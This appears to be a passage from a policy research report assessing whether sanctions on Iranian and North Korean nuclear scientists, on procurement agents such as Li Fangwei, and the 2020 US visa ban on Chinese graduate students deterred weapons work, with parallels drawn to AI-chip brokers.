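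The UN removed the names on October 18, 2023, when the targeted sanctions expired under the terms of the 2015 nuclear deal, and restored them on September 28, 2025. *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* now contains 43 people, the most recent of whom was added in April 2012. Japan's Ministry of Finance (2025) also counts 78 organisations on it. At least two of the scientists were already dead when their names were restored. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's former nuclear weapons programme, died in an attack in 2020, and Israel killed Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani three months before the list was restored.

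### Limits on North Korean science

The UN listed several North Korean nuclear officials in July 2009. One of them, Hwang Sok-hwa, had sat on a committee of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international physics centre in Russia, according to the UN entry that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission reproduces.

The UN Security Council later restricted that kind of contact for the whole country. In resolution 2321 of 2016, it ordered member states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone officially sponsored by or representing North Korea. A legal text published by Better Regulation includes an exception for medical exchanges and shows that the UN's limits on specialised teaching of North Koreans cover "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". This sets a UN precedent for restricting training in parts of computer science, although the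 restriction is based on students' nationality rather than their conduct.

The measures did not end the careers of the most important people. Ri Hong Sop, a former director of the Yongbyon nuclear research centre, went on the UN list in 2009. Park and Kim of Reuters reported in September 2017 that he was running the Nuclear Weapons Institute. Hours before North Korea's sixth nuclear test, state media published photographs of him with Kim Jong Un beside a new warhead. His government had also decorated him. North Korea is a poor test of deterrence, though, because few scientists there can refuse a state post or move abroad.

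### SPND and the listings of March 2019

The United States lists weapons scientists mainly under Executive Order 13382, which President George W. Bush issued in June 2005. The order covers people whose activities contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and anyone who supports a listed organisation or acts on its behalf. Once the government has listed an organisation, it can therefore list employees for the work they do there.

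The United States used the order most extensively against scientists at SPND, Iran's Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program* reprints the official American account. Fakhrizadeh had led the Amad Plan, a secret nuclear weapons project that Iran halted in late 2003. He founded SPND in February 2011, and it employed as many as 1,500 people, including many researchers from the Amad Plan. US officials were concerned that SPND kept the old team together in case Iran decided to build a bomb, though they did not claim it was building one. The United States had listed Fakhrizadeh in 2008 and SPND in 2014.

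On March 22, 2019, the Treasury and the State Department listed 14 people and 17 organisations linked to SPND. Fourteen of the organisations were research groups and centres working in fields including explosives, lasers, acoustics, biotechnology and computer security. The other three were front or cover companies. One was called Paradise Medical Pioneers but made composites, steels and polymers for customers including SPND.

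The 14 people included managers and specialists. Mohammad Reza Mehdipur headed the Shahid Karimi Group, which worked on explosives and missiles. Jalal Emami Gharah Hajjlu had researched weapons systems in the same group, and Mohammad Javad Safari was a calculations and measurement expert in another. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration blacklists Iranian nuclear weapons scientists* quotes a US official who described the targets as the organisation's "intellectual firepower", from senior management down to "working-level staff".

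The official descriptions of Hajjlu and Safari give a job and a field of expertise but no particular act. The legal ground for listing Safari was support for the group that employed him. Legally, he was listed for his conduct, but in practice this was close to listing him for where he worked.

The people listed were not especially young. A notice OFAC (2025) published six years after the action gives birth dates for 12 of them. Half were born in 1973 or earlier, and only one, a commercial manager who handled imports, was born after 1980.

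### A warning to the next generation

The officials who announced the 2019 action said it was aimed at people who had not yet joined SPND. AFP's *US sanctions Iran nuclear researchers, warns of future work* (2019) quotes one official as saying the sanctions should make SPND "as unattractive as possible" and "make it hard to recruit the next generation of illicit nuclear weapons scientists". Another official told reporters that any association with SPND or its groups would make young professionals "radioactive". The State Department told Iranian scientists they could either use their skills outside the weapons field or work for a weapons organisation and risk sanctions.

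This is the clearest official statement of the deterrence theory. If the theory is right, SPND should have found it harder to fill posts after March 2019 and had to offer higher pay or accept weaker candidates. Junior staff not yet listed should have been more likely to leave. Some listed scientists might have resigned and asked OFAC to take them off the list. People who joined anyway should have had fewer chances to study, publish and work abroad.

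The threat also depends on a recruit knowing who the employer is. The 2019 action may have helped by publicly connecting harmless-sounding companies to SPND. An engineer with an offer from Paradise Medical Pioneers, who might previously have thought it made medical equipment, could now look the company up and find the connection.

There were also reasons to expect a weak effect. The new list had 14 people on it and there were as many as 1,500 employees, so an ordinary member of staff had less than a one in a hundred chance of being listed. The listing was an American measure, not a UN one, so it did not oblige Russia or China to refuse anyone entry. As with any American asset freeze, the United States could block little if a scientist's salary and savings were in Iran.

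Officials expected the sanctions to hurt the scientists mostly through lost opportunities abroad. According to the Washington Examiner, they expected the sanctions to hamper the scientists' travel and their research at foreign universities. The State Department added that foreigners who gave the listed people material support could face sanctions themselves. A university in Germany would probably take that risk seriously, though a defence institute in Moscow might not.

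### What the listed scientists did next

It is possible to follow a few careers in some detail.

| Person | First listing | Post at the time | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | UN, March 2007 | Senior scientist at Iran's defence ministry | Head of the Atomic Energy Organization, 2011–2013 |
| Mohammad Eslami | UN, March 2008 | Head of a defence research and training institute | Head of the Atomic Energy Organization from 2021 |
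| Ri Hong Sop | UN, July 2009 | Former director of the Yongbyon research centre | Head of North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Institute by 2017 |
| Reza Mozaffarinia | US, May 2013 | Official acting for Iran's defence ministry | Director of SPND by October 2025 |
| Mohammad Reza Mehdipur | US, March 2019 | Head of SPND's Shahid Karimi Group | Head of SPND's Shahid Chamran Group by May 2025 |
| Mehdi Tehranchi | US Entity List, March 2020 | President of Islamic Azad University | Same post until his death in June 2025 |

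The UN listed the nuclear physicist Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani in March 2007, and he later led Iran's atomic energy agency, according to Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani*. World Nuclear News' *New Iranian nuclear chief named* reports that attackers on motorcycles threw a bomb at his car in November 2010, injuring him and his wife. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad appointed him to run the agency in 2011. He later sat in parliament and ran for president.

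Abbasi-Davani's standing at home did not suffer. He received a national award for professors in 2007, the year the UN listed him, according to *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear programmes. The institute also reports that he said on Iranian television, not long before his death, that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. The listing may have improved his reputation in his own circle, although the American warning assumed that a listing would damage a scientist's reputation.

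Eslami, a civil engineer, took over the same agency in 2021. Karimi (2021), in *Iran Appoints Ex-Roads Minister as Head of Nuclear Agency*, reported that he had also been a deputy defence minister since his UN listing. DW reported that he kept the job under a new president in August 2024. A UN travel ban did not disqualify either Abbasi-Davani or Eslami from leading an agency with a great deal of foreign business.

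The Mehdipur listed in 2019 is almost certainly the man listed in 2025, although no single document proves it. The 2019 announcement described an SPND official who led the Shahid Karimi Group and had worked on explosion and shock research. The U.S. State Department's *Imposition of New U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research* (2025) describes a "longtime" SPND official with the same name and research background who by then led the Shahid Chamran Group. OFAC's notice gives a birth date of August 6, 1975, but the 2025 fact sheet gives none. His new post looks like a sideways move, and the State Department listed him again under the same executive order.

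Mozaffarinia rose further after the Treasury listed him in May 2013 for acting on behalf of the defence ministry. By October 2025 he was the director of SPND, according to the U.S. State Department's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025). Between those dates, the United States had listed SPND and a group of its staff, which evidently did not stop him from taking charge of it.

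Notes in the UN's restored list record that three of the listed men, including Eslami, became deputy ministers. They also show that Mohajerani, the production manager from the conversion plant, received an Iranian diplomatic passport in June 2014, six years after his listing. Iran was apparently willing to send him abroad on official business, but the notes don't show whether any country let him in.

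Other people also took the jobs that listed people left. When Mehdipur moved, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber became head of the Shahid Karimi Group, whose two previous known leaders were both on the SDN List. He must have known he could be listed too, and the State Department listed him in May 2025. But he was about 50 and had a long history in the field, so his choice is weak evidence of what a 25-year-old physicist would do.

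### What the table cannot show

The table is biased towards people who stayed in the programme, because much of the information comes from sanctions announcements. The State Department names people who are still working on the programme. If Mehdipur had left SPND in 2020 to teach in a secondary school, he would probably not have appeared in the 2025 fact sheet or in the table. Nine of the 14 people listed in March 2019 do not appear in the later American announcements or on Israel's list of the scientists it killed in 2025. Some may have left, and others may still be in the same jobs. The later career of Haleh Bakhtiar, the magnesium specialist, is just as unclear.

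The people on the lists had also committed to their work long before they were listed. Abbasi-Davani joined Iran's Revolutionary Guard after the 1979 revolution and had spent decades on military research. Many of the people listed in 2019 had come from the Amad Plan, and most had built their careers at Iranian institutions. The listing penalized them but did not offer an attractive way out. Even a scientist who wanted to leave would have needed permission from a secretive military employer, and then a long process at OFAC to be removed from the list.

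The people who matter most to the deterrence theory are those who never joined. Suppose that in 2019 SPND offered posts to 100 young physicists and 20 refused because they hoped to work in Europe. The American policy would have had a substantial effect, but none of the 20 would appear on any list, and they would have good reasons not to talk about the offer. If all 100 had accepted, the public record would look almost the same, so the careers in the table of listed scientists do not refute the claim about recruitment.

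A proper test would need SPND's own records, or at least data on its pay and the qualifications of its new staff before and after March 2019. Interviews with Iranian physicists who emigrated might also help, although they would tend to overstate their reluctance to work on weapons.

### Recruitment, foreign study and publishing

The best evidence on recruitment concerns the years before the 2019 action. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a 2016 agreement between a branch of Islamic Azad University and the Institute of Applied Physics. The agreement covered equipping radiation laboratories, joint research and recruiting postgraduate students for the institute. The Institute of Applied Physics had the same street address and telephone number as SPND. Ruhollah Ghaderi Barmi, whom the United States listed in 2019, signed for the institute.

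SPND had been on the American list for two years when the agreement was made. The listing had not cut it off from universities, and it could approach students under another name. A student who joined might not have learned who the real employer was until it was awkward to leave. It is unclear how many students the agreement brought in.

Some of these scientists trained abroad, mostly in Russia. Of the 11 nuclear scientists whom Israel named as killed in June 2025, at least three had Russian doctorates, and most of the others had studied in Iran. The three earned their degrees between 1997 and 2004, before the first UN sanctions. An American visa ban would not have affected their education, but a UN travel ban might have if Russia had enforced it.

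Contact with Russia continued in the 2020s. In an October 2025 fact sheet, the State Department accused the Iranian company DamavandTec of arranging for nuclear experts to travel there in search of sensitive technology and expertise. The fact sheet does not name the travellers, so some or all may not have been under sanctions. But it suggests that at least some people working for Iran's nuclear programme could still travel abroad.

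Several of the scientists published extensively. Tehranchi, a specialist in condensed matter physics, wrote at least 98 journal articles, and Abbasi-Davani wrote more than 40. Akbar Motallebizadeh and Sa'id Borji, both listed in 2019, published a paper together in *Diamond and Related Materials* in 2009. These career totals and examples don't show whether a listing hurts a scientist's publishing. That would require comparing the years before and after the listing, ideally against similar colleagues who were never listed. The publication records exist, so this would be one of the easier parts of the theory to test.

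By 2025, US officials described their aim differently. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* (2025) describes the May action as an effort to "delay and degrade" SPND's ability to do nuclear weapons research. It does not mention young scientists or recruitment. This may be only a difference in drafting, but the newer aim is more modest and easier to defend when the people listed are in their fifties.

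### The killings

In June 2025, a month after the May action, Israel killed many of Iran's senior nuclear scientists during the 12-Day War. The killings made the evidence on sanctions much harder to interpret. The Israeli military named 11 of the scientists. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the total at almost 20, though it found no public link between some of the others and the weapons programme.

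Seven of the 11 were already under American sanctions: Abbasi-Davani, Tehranchi, Seddighi Saber and four of the people listed in March 2019. The State Department listed an eighth, Ali Bakouei, in October 2025, apparently unaware that Israel had counted him among the dead.

Israel also warned a much larger group of scientists through social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. If young Iranians have avoided SPND since then, fear of being killed is a far more likely reason than fear of having their assets frozen.

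Six scientists died in attacks before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012, and Fakhrizadeh was killed only 20 months after the 2019 listings. Young physicists could have seen an American listing as a sign that foreign intelligence services knew their names. If so, sanctions in Iran deterred people partly through the threat of assassination, which most AI engineers would not face.

It is also hard to tell from the ages of the dead whether the programme had trouble finding successors. The 11 scientists were 60 years old on average, but Israel was trying to kill the most experienced people, who would be old in any programme. One Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, admitted that filling the gap would take time.

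### Should governments list universities?

To reduce recruitment, the obvious next step is to target the places where recruits study, and Bodetti and Lincy (2020) argue for this in *The Academic Pipeline to Iran's Nuclear Program*. They start with five scientists whom the Commerce Department added to the Entity List in March 2020. All five had worked on the Amad Plan, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *New Sanctions Against Iranian Scientists Underscore Importance of IAEA Investigation in Iran* (2020), and all had held university posts.

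Bodetti and Lincy describe close ties between Iran's universities and its defence and intelligence ministries. Malek Ashtar University belongs to the defence ministry and oversaw a research centre whose studies could help make nuclear explosives. One of the five, Kamran Daneshjou, was Iran's science minister from 2009 to 2013 and vetted university applicants with the intelligence ministry. Another, Ali Mehdipour Omrani, allegedly researched explosives at a military base as part of his doctorate. Some of these claims come from Iranian dissident groups that Bodetti and Lincy call controversial.

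They recommend sanctions on more universities, or on particular research centres within them. The United States had sanctioned Malek Ashtar but not several others on European or Japanese lists, including Shahid Beheshti and Sharif University of Technology. They also think the five scientists should have been put on the much harsher SDN List.

Later evidence strengthens the claim that universities and the weapons programme were connected. Ten of the 11 scientists on Israel's list had university positions, and five were professors at Shahid Beheshti University. The Institute for Science and International Security believes that Abbasi-Davani and his colleagues deliberately taught the skills a weapons programme would need, so that the secret projects could recruit trained people.

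The counterargument is that most people at these universities have nothing to do with weapons. Bodetti and Lincy accept this and warn that broad measures could harm the finances and reputations of uninvolved academics and students. They note that earlier sanctions drew complaints about damage to ordinary Iranian science. Listing a university can also harm its researchers directly, because a conference may turn them away whatever their subject, as the NeurIPS rules show.

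Listing a whole university also weakens the warning officials gave in 2019, when the State Department told young scientists they could avoid sanctions by choosing work outside the weapons field. A medical physics student at Shahid Beheshti who does that would still have to name a listed university on every application abroad. If the student faces much the same obstacles either way, the threat gives them no reason to refuse an offer from SPND, and the offer may even become more attractive. Listing a particular laboratory avoids most of this problem, as long as students can find out which laboratory it is before they join.

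## What happened to the procurement agents who were listed?

A procurement agent is a middleman who buys controlled goods abroad for a weapons or technology programme. Agents depend on foreign banks, suppliers and shipping companies, so a listing can hurt them more than it hurts a scientist paid by a state laboratory. The best-documented case is Li Fangwei, a Chinese metals trader also known as Karl Lee. American sanctions cost him payments and eventually nearly $7 million, but he was reportedly still supplying Iran's missile programme almost five years after the United States listed him personally.

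### How an agent buys for a weapons programme

Two American announcements from May 2026 show how the work is done. The Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran's Military* describes how Ali Majd Sepehr, a businessman in Iran, obtained computer equipment from American companies. The Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Disrupts Networks Supplying Weapons and UAV Components to Iran* covers attempts to buy weapons in China. A typical purchase has five steps:

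1. The programme tells the agent what it needs. Sepehr, for example, looked for spectrum analysers, which measure radio signals, for a company that Iran's defence ministry controls. A personal listing has little effect here, because the customer is at home and is often on the list already.
2. The agent sets up a front company with a harmless name. The 50 Percent Rule can extend a listed agent's freeze to the company, but a bank first has to discover who owns it.
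3. The agent gives the seller a false end user, meaning a false account of who will use the goods. Sepehr posed as small American businesses and created web domains to match. A seller who checks names against the SDN List will refuse a listed agent, but only if the agent's real name appears somewhere in the order.
4. Someone pays. In the weapons case, a company in Dubai sent millions of dollars to a company in Hong Kong, while other firms in Hong Kong and Belarus acted as intermediaries to hide the Iranian customer. A listing interferes most at this step, if the payment is in dollars and a bank recognises the agent.
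5. The goods travel through a third country. Sepehr's partner paid American freight forwarders, which are companies that arrange shipping, to send equipment to Dubai. Front companies there received it, and he arranged its re-export to Iran. An American forwarder may not work for a listed person, but a forwarder in Dubai may be willing to.

A listing works mainly where a bank, seller or shipper checks names, and much of an agent's skill is in keeping the real name off the documents.

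### Li Fangwei's trade with Iran

Li worked in Dalian, a port in northeastern China, where his first company, LIMMT, opened in 1998. According to the Manhattan District Attorney's account, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Indictment of a Chinese Citizen and his Company for Violation of Sanctions* (2009), LIMMT sold ordinary metals to commercial customers around the world, mainly for dollars, and specialised metals to companies belonging to Iran's military, mainly for euros.

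The Treasury put LIMMT on the SDN List on June 13, 2006. This stopped numerous payments to the company, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases*. Li opened front companies to get around this, and his customers became confused. LIMMT asked one of them to pay a company with a new name and account number because "otherwise, the money can be blocked as of last time". It asked another to tell American officials that the new company had nothing to do with LIMMT.

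The freeze may have hurt Li's legitimate business more than his sales to Iran, since his ordinary customers were the ones who usually paid in dollars. The District Attorney said that from November 2006 to September 2008 LIMMT used false names to send and receive dozens of payments through American banks. In the almost three years after the listing, its shipments to Iran included 15,000 kilograms of an aluminium alloy used almost exclusively in long-range missiles and 24,500 kilograms of maraging steel, a very strong steel used in missiles and uranium centrifuges.

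On April 7, 2009, the District Attorney announced an indictment of Li and LIMMT on 118 counts, all but one for falsifying business records. The Treasury listed Li personally the same day and added eight of LIMMT's front companies to the list as aliases. *The talented Mr Lee* (Gibson, 2024), a review of a book by four German journalists, says the case began when an associate in South Africa mistakenly sent a payment through Citibank.

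Li kept trading with Iran after he was personally listed. Before the listing, he had been negotiating to sell Iran 400 gyroscopes and 600 accelerometers, sensors that help guide missiles. In 2011 he reportedly agreed to supply 1,500 of these devices, enough for about 500 missiles, according to Iran Watch's *Li Fang Wei*. The profile also cites a senior State Department official who said Li was still supplying Iran's missile organisations in March 2014.

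The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014), by two researchers from Project Alpha, a group at King's College London that studies illicit trade, explains how Li stayed in business. He repeatedly created new companies soon after the United States listed old ones, and let the business licences of some listed companies lapse. In 2008 the Chinese authorities seem to have stopped him from registering companies in his own name, so he used the names of his mother, other relatives and possibly business associates. American prosecutors eventually had 26 company names. The researchers matched these to only 12 companies in Chinese records, all of which used one or both of the same two addresses.

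Li was also becoming a manufacturer. The researchers linked him to a large graphite factory outside Dalian, run by a company called Sinotech, and found signs that he was preparing to make gyroscopes. A trader who makes his own goods needs fewer outside suppliers, so fewer people might check his name.

### The seizure and the reward

In late April 2014, the Justice Department announced seven federal charges against Li Fangwei, including money laundering and wire fraud. It said that since 2006 Li had used front companies for more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth over $8.5 million in total. At the same time, the Treasury listed eight more front companies, and the Commerce Department put nine of Li's Chinese suppliers on the Entity List. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, according to Iran Watch's *Reward for Information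 on Li Fangwei* (2014).

The government also seized $6,895,000. Li's money was in Chinese banks, but those banks held dollar accounts at banks in the United States, and American law allows the government to take an equivalent sum from such an account. The Justice Department did not accuse the banks of wrongdoing, but a bank that loses millions of dollars in New York because of one customer has good reason to close that customer's account.

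The seizure probably cost Li more than any other single action against him. It equalled about four fifths of the dollar transactions that prosecutors had identified over eight years. The Diplomat puts the seizure higher, at $8.6 million, and reports that Li earned $10 million from the network's trade with Iran between 2009 and 2013.

The earlier listings helped make the seizure possible. A Chinese trader can normally sell steel for dollars without breaking any American law, but once LIMMT and Li were on the SDN List, they needed a licence. Their hidden payments were therefore crimes, and prosecutors could seek to seize the money. Arnold (2018), in *Solving the jurisdictional conundrum*, describes civil seizure as a way to reach such networks in countries that do not cooperate with American investigators, but one that has its own political and legal consequences.

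China did not cooperate. RFE/RL reported that on April 30 a foreign ministry spokesman rejected the charges and objected to the United States using its own law against Chinese companies and individuals. The Diplomat found that China had taken little or no action against Li in ten years, despite repeated requests from Western governments. But on several occasions, American officials asked China to act against companies that had closed or had never existed.

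### Li's network after 2014

The 2014 listings led Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, to remove Sinotech from its online marketplace that November, according to Project Alpha's *The great takedown* (2014). Other companies were slower to act. The following June, Project Alpha (2015) found Li's advertisements on at least 15 other Chinese trading sites.

The United States kept sanctioning Li. In August 2015, the State Department again sanctioned him under a law on weapons sales to Iran, North Korea and Syria. Further rounds followed on April 30, 2018 (Federal Register, 2018), and May 14, 2019 (Federal Register, 2019). These later sanctions mainly barred Li from American government contracts and assistance, which probably meant little since he was already on the SDN List and wanted by the FBI.

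*Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) used Chinese court files, company registers and trade data to trace Li's network. Liu concluded that Li was almost certainly still active in Dalian and trying to export graphite. The network was in its fourth version, with new owners and officers on paper but the same people and factory. Li's relatives and associates worked as its sales representatives, lawyers and shareholders. He had also registered shares in the name of a dead woman, believed to be his mother.

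Liu also found signs of financial pressure. In 2015 and 2016, the network sued Chinese companies to make them complete sales to it, in some cases after local export control officials had intervened. It then claimed damages for lost profits. Liu thought Li may have been trying to recover what the Americans had seized. In September 2018, local authorities ordered Sinotech to stop work, officially over environmental concerns.

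Li may have gone to prison the next year. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) reviews the evidence from a German documentary. Li's older brother could not reach him, and a neighbour in Dalian told the film's journalists that he was in jail. American officials who had often talked about him also went quiet. Gibson notes that China has never confirmed an arrest. If Li is in prison, Chinese police did what 13 years of American sanctions on him and his companies had not. His offence is unknown, so we cannot tell whether American pressure contributed.

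Karl Lee's business seems to have continued without him. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, allegedly a Sinotech employee, for supplying Iran with isostatic graphite from at least March 2019 to September 2022. This dense material can be made into rocket nozzles and missile nose tips. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) describes how Qiao used a new front company, Lexing, to receive transfers of $6,255 and $8,840 from New York.

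The film crew found Sinotech's factory rusting and empty in August 2021. But Krzyzaniak points to a satellite image from that October showing a truck beside the warehouse, and to company records listing at least eight employees in 2023. Li's younger brother, who owned 76% of the company, told the journalists that it was running.

The two transfers are far smaller than the $8.5 million that prosecutors traced to Li. The network may have shrunk, or Qiao may have learned to keep most payments away from New York. The charges cover only the dollar payments that investigators found, so they are a poor measure of how much graphite reached Iran.

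### The Khan network, sanctioned after it had collapsed

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist known as the father of Pakistan's atomic bomb, ran a much more dangerous network. He and his associates supplied Iran and Libya with centrifuge parts and designs, and gave Libya designs for a nuclear weapon. On January 12, 2009, the State Department announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies from the network. Ten of the people, including Khan, faced asset freezes under Executive Order 13382, which the Treasury used against Li three months later.

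By the time A.Q. Khan and his associates were sanctioned, there was little left of their network to disrupt. The official announcement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), said the network was believed to be "no longer operating". Khan had publicly admitted his role in 2004, though he later took this back, and many of his associates were in custody, on trial or already convicted. The announcement credits Pakistan, Malaysia, Switzerland, South Africa and several other governments with helping to investigate and shut down the network.

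The State Department gave two main reasons for acting so late: it wanted to stop the same people from starting again and to warn others. An American official also said parts of the network might still be active, according to The Himalayan Times' *US sanctions against Khan, nuclear aides*.

Arrests and investigations in the countries where its members lived had already broken up the Khan network before the sanctions, so the fact that it did not return doesn't show that the sanctions worked. Li had similar skills and faced more American sanctions, but he lived in a country that left him alone for at least a decade.

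Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan who was one of Khan's middlemen, later asked for the sanctions against him to be lifted. Visual Compliance's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions* (2019) reports that the State Department decided to end its sanctions nearly 11 years after imposing them. Such a long wait would not encourage many other agents to stop.

### Iran's buyers in China and Hong Kong in 2026

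The United States continued to list Iran's procurement agents in 2026, and did so more often after its war with Iran began on February 28. The May 8 round covered ten people and companies. The only person in China named in that round was Li Genping, who managed sales, purchasing and finances at Hitex. The Treasury accused Hitex of supplying or trying to supply an Iranian firm with carbon fibre and other aerospace materials worth millions of dollars, for use by the Revolutionary Guards' missile and drone organisation.

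The same round included Mustad, a Hong Kong company that had allegedly handled payments for the Revolutionary Guards' weapons purchases. The Treasury did not list any of Mustad's staff at first. A month later, on June 10, it listed the company's sole director, Liu Boyu, and two employees, Wang Hongyi and Xu Lichun, according to the Treasury's *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran's Military and Weapons Programs*.

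Listing only Mustad would have left Liu free to do what Li Fangwei did after 2006. The two employees also matter, because either could have taken over the business.

The June round also named Manuchehr Golchin, an Iranian in China who allegedly arranged purchases for Iran's defence ministry, and his Chinese associate Meng Shaopei. Meng owned one Hong Kong company outright and helped manage another that Golchin chaired. Between these two rounds, on May 29, the Treasury listed Sepehr's network, including four sales managers at his company in Iran.

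In July, the Treasury Department listed seven more people and companies, in Iran, Nigeria, Italy and Russia (*Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime*). In August, it acted against a scheme to buy equipment for missile development and nuclear research. On September 29, the US sanctioned 13 people and organisations, some of them in China, Hong Kong, Russia and Pakistan (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*).

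### Replacement and disruption

The agents changed from round to round, but their customers were mostly the same. The United States had listed Iran's defence ministry and the Revolutionary Guards in 2007. One Iranian purchasing body, on the list since 2012, was using a new name by 2026. Hitex's alleged customer had been on the list since September 2023. As long as these organisations can pay for what they order, someone can earn a living by supplying them.

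However, a new name on the list does not prove that a new person has entered the trade. The Treasury described one Russian woman listed in July as a "longtime procurement agent", so she had evidently been working well before it listed her. Better intelligence or higher demand could also produce more listings. The Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* said in April that Iran was trying to rebuild its capacity to make missiles.

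There is better evidence that listings make the trade slower and more expensive. Li lost payments, had to explain new company names to his customers, and later spent time suing his suppliers. A network that needs one company to send money, another to receive it and two more to hide the customer presumably has to pay all four. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what Iran paid for the same goods, and how long deliveries took, before and after a listing. The American announcements don't include these figures, and many describe attempted purchases without indicating whether anything arrived.

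Arnold and Salisbury find in *Going it Alone* that American enforcement abroad can disrupt hidden networks effectively. But they argue that it also gives other countries less reason to meet their duties under Security Council resolution 1540, which requires states to outlaw this trade. This could be a serious drawback, because the Khan network collapsed as a result of action by many governments.

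### How far the parallel with AI-chip brokers goes

A broker who smuggles AI chips does much the same work as Li or Sepehr. The broker needs a company that looks legitimate, a believable end user, a way to pay and a shipping route through a third country. Sepehr's case is the closest match because his network was buying computer hardware and software licences. The warning signs Cheng lists for suppliers would also apply to chip sales. They include a customer with no visible business, vague answers about who will use the goods, and an order that doesn't fit the customer's line of work.

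In some ways, a chip broker is more exposed than Li was. Li could buy graphite from Chinese producers and eventually make it himself, but no broker can make an advanced AI chip. A few companies supply these chips, and they have strong reasons to obey American law, although a broker can also buy further down the supply chain. A large order of AI servers costs many millions of dollars, which is harder to hide than Qiao's transfer of $6,255. Delay also hurts a chip broker more, because AI chips lose much of their value when a better generation comes out, while graphite is just as useful a year later.

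Brokers are easier to replace than AI researchers. A researcher may need ten years of training, whereas a new broker mainly needs a company, a bank account and some contacts. Contacts are the hardest of these to get, but colleagues and relatives often share them already, as Li's brother and Qiao apparently did. Listing several members of a firm at once, as the Treasury did with Mustad, makes it harder for the next person to take over, but a determined buyer can still go to another firm.

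The attitude of the government where the broker lives probably matters more than any of this. Where the authorities detain smuggling suspects, as Taiwan has done, a listing adds little to what the police can do. China has been trying to get more advanced chips, so it has even less reason to stop a chip broker in Shenzhen than it had to stop Li in Dalian. In China, a listing and the seizure of dollar payments may be the strongest measures the United States has, though neither has much effect on a broker paid in yuan.

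## What did the US visa ban tied to military-civil fusion do?

The visa ban that President Donald Trump introduced in May 2020 names no individuals, unlike the government lists of nuclear scientists and procurement agents. It keeps Chinese graduate students and researchers out of the United States if they have studied or worked at institutions that American officials link to China's military. Consular officers refused 1,964 visas under it in the 2021 fiscal year, and some students never applied because they expected a refusal. There is much less public evidence about how much technology the ban has protected.

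### Who the ban covers

Trump (2020) issued *Proclamation 10043* under the President's general power to suspend the entry of a class of foreigners. It took effect on June 1, 2020, and applies to Chinese nationals who want to study or do research in the United States on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors, including many visiting researchers). It does not apply to people coming for undergraduate study.

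A graduate student or researcher falls under the ban by having any one of four ties to a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion:

- funding that the person currently receives from it;
- a job there, now or in the past;
- study there, now or in the past;
- research there or on its behalf, now or in the past.

Only the funding has to be current, so the ban still covers someone who left such a university fifteen years ago.

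The ban exempts green card holders, the spouses of US citizens and green card holders, and anyone whose entry officials consider to be in the national interest. It also exempts people in fields that "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion, but AI researchers can hardly rely on this exemption. A State Department fact sheet named AI as a technology of concern, along with semiconductors and quantum computing, according to Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021).

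The proclamation does not define "implements" or "supports", and it does not list the organisations or the exempt fields. It leaves those decisions to the Secretary of State and other officials. Thomas (2020) noted in *Trump Clamps Down on Chinese Grad Students and Researchers* that neither government kept a public list of institutions that contribute to military-civil fusion.

The ban is status-based, so an officer does not have to find that the applicant has done anything wrong or plans to. The proclamation's reasoning is that people with ties to the Chinese army are "at high risk of being exploited or co-opted". *Students Hit Out at US Visa Refusals* (Zhu, 2021), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes a handwritten note on one student's refusal sheet giving the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology".

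### How many students could it block?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) had to guess which universities the government meant, and they assumed 11. Seven were the "Seven Sons of National Defense", civilian universities that China's industry ministry supervises and that have long had close ties to the arms industry. The other four were on the Entity List.

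They then looked at Chinese universities' reports on what each year's graduates do next. The 11 universities had about 86,000 graduates in 2019. Of these, 8,779 continued their studies abroad, including an estimated 2,847 in the United States.

Their second source was an American survey that asks people finishing doctorates where they earned their first degree. In 2017, 5,624 of the new doctorate holders were Chinese citizens with a Chinese first degree, and 546 of those had earned it at one of the 11 universities. Almost all of the 546 had worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The researchers compared the two sources and inferred that about three quarters of the students the ban would affect were heading for master's degrees rather than doctorates.

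Zwetsloot and colleagues treated 2,850 as a minimum because the university reports miss anyone who took a job before applying. Many of these people would have worked at Huawei, the most common employer of graduates from China's best universities. To allow for them, and for students with suspect funding or from other universities, the researchers estimated a total of 3,000 to 5,000 a year, or 16% to 27% of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start STEM graduate programmes in the United States each year.

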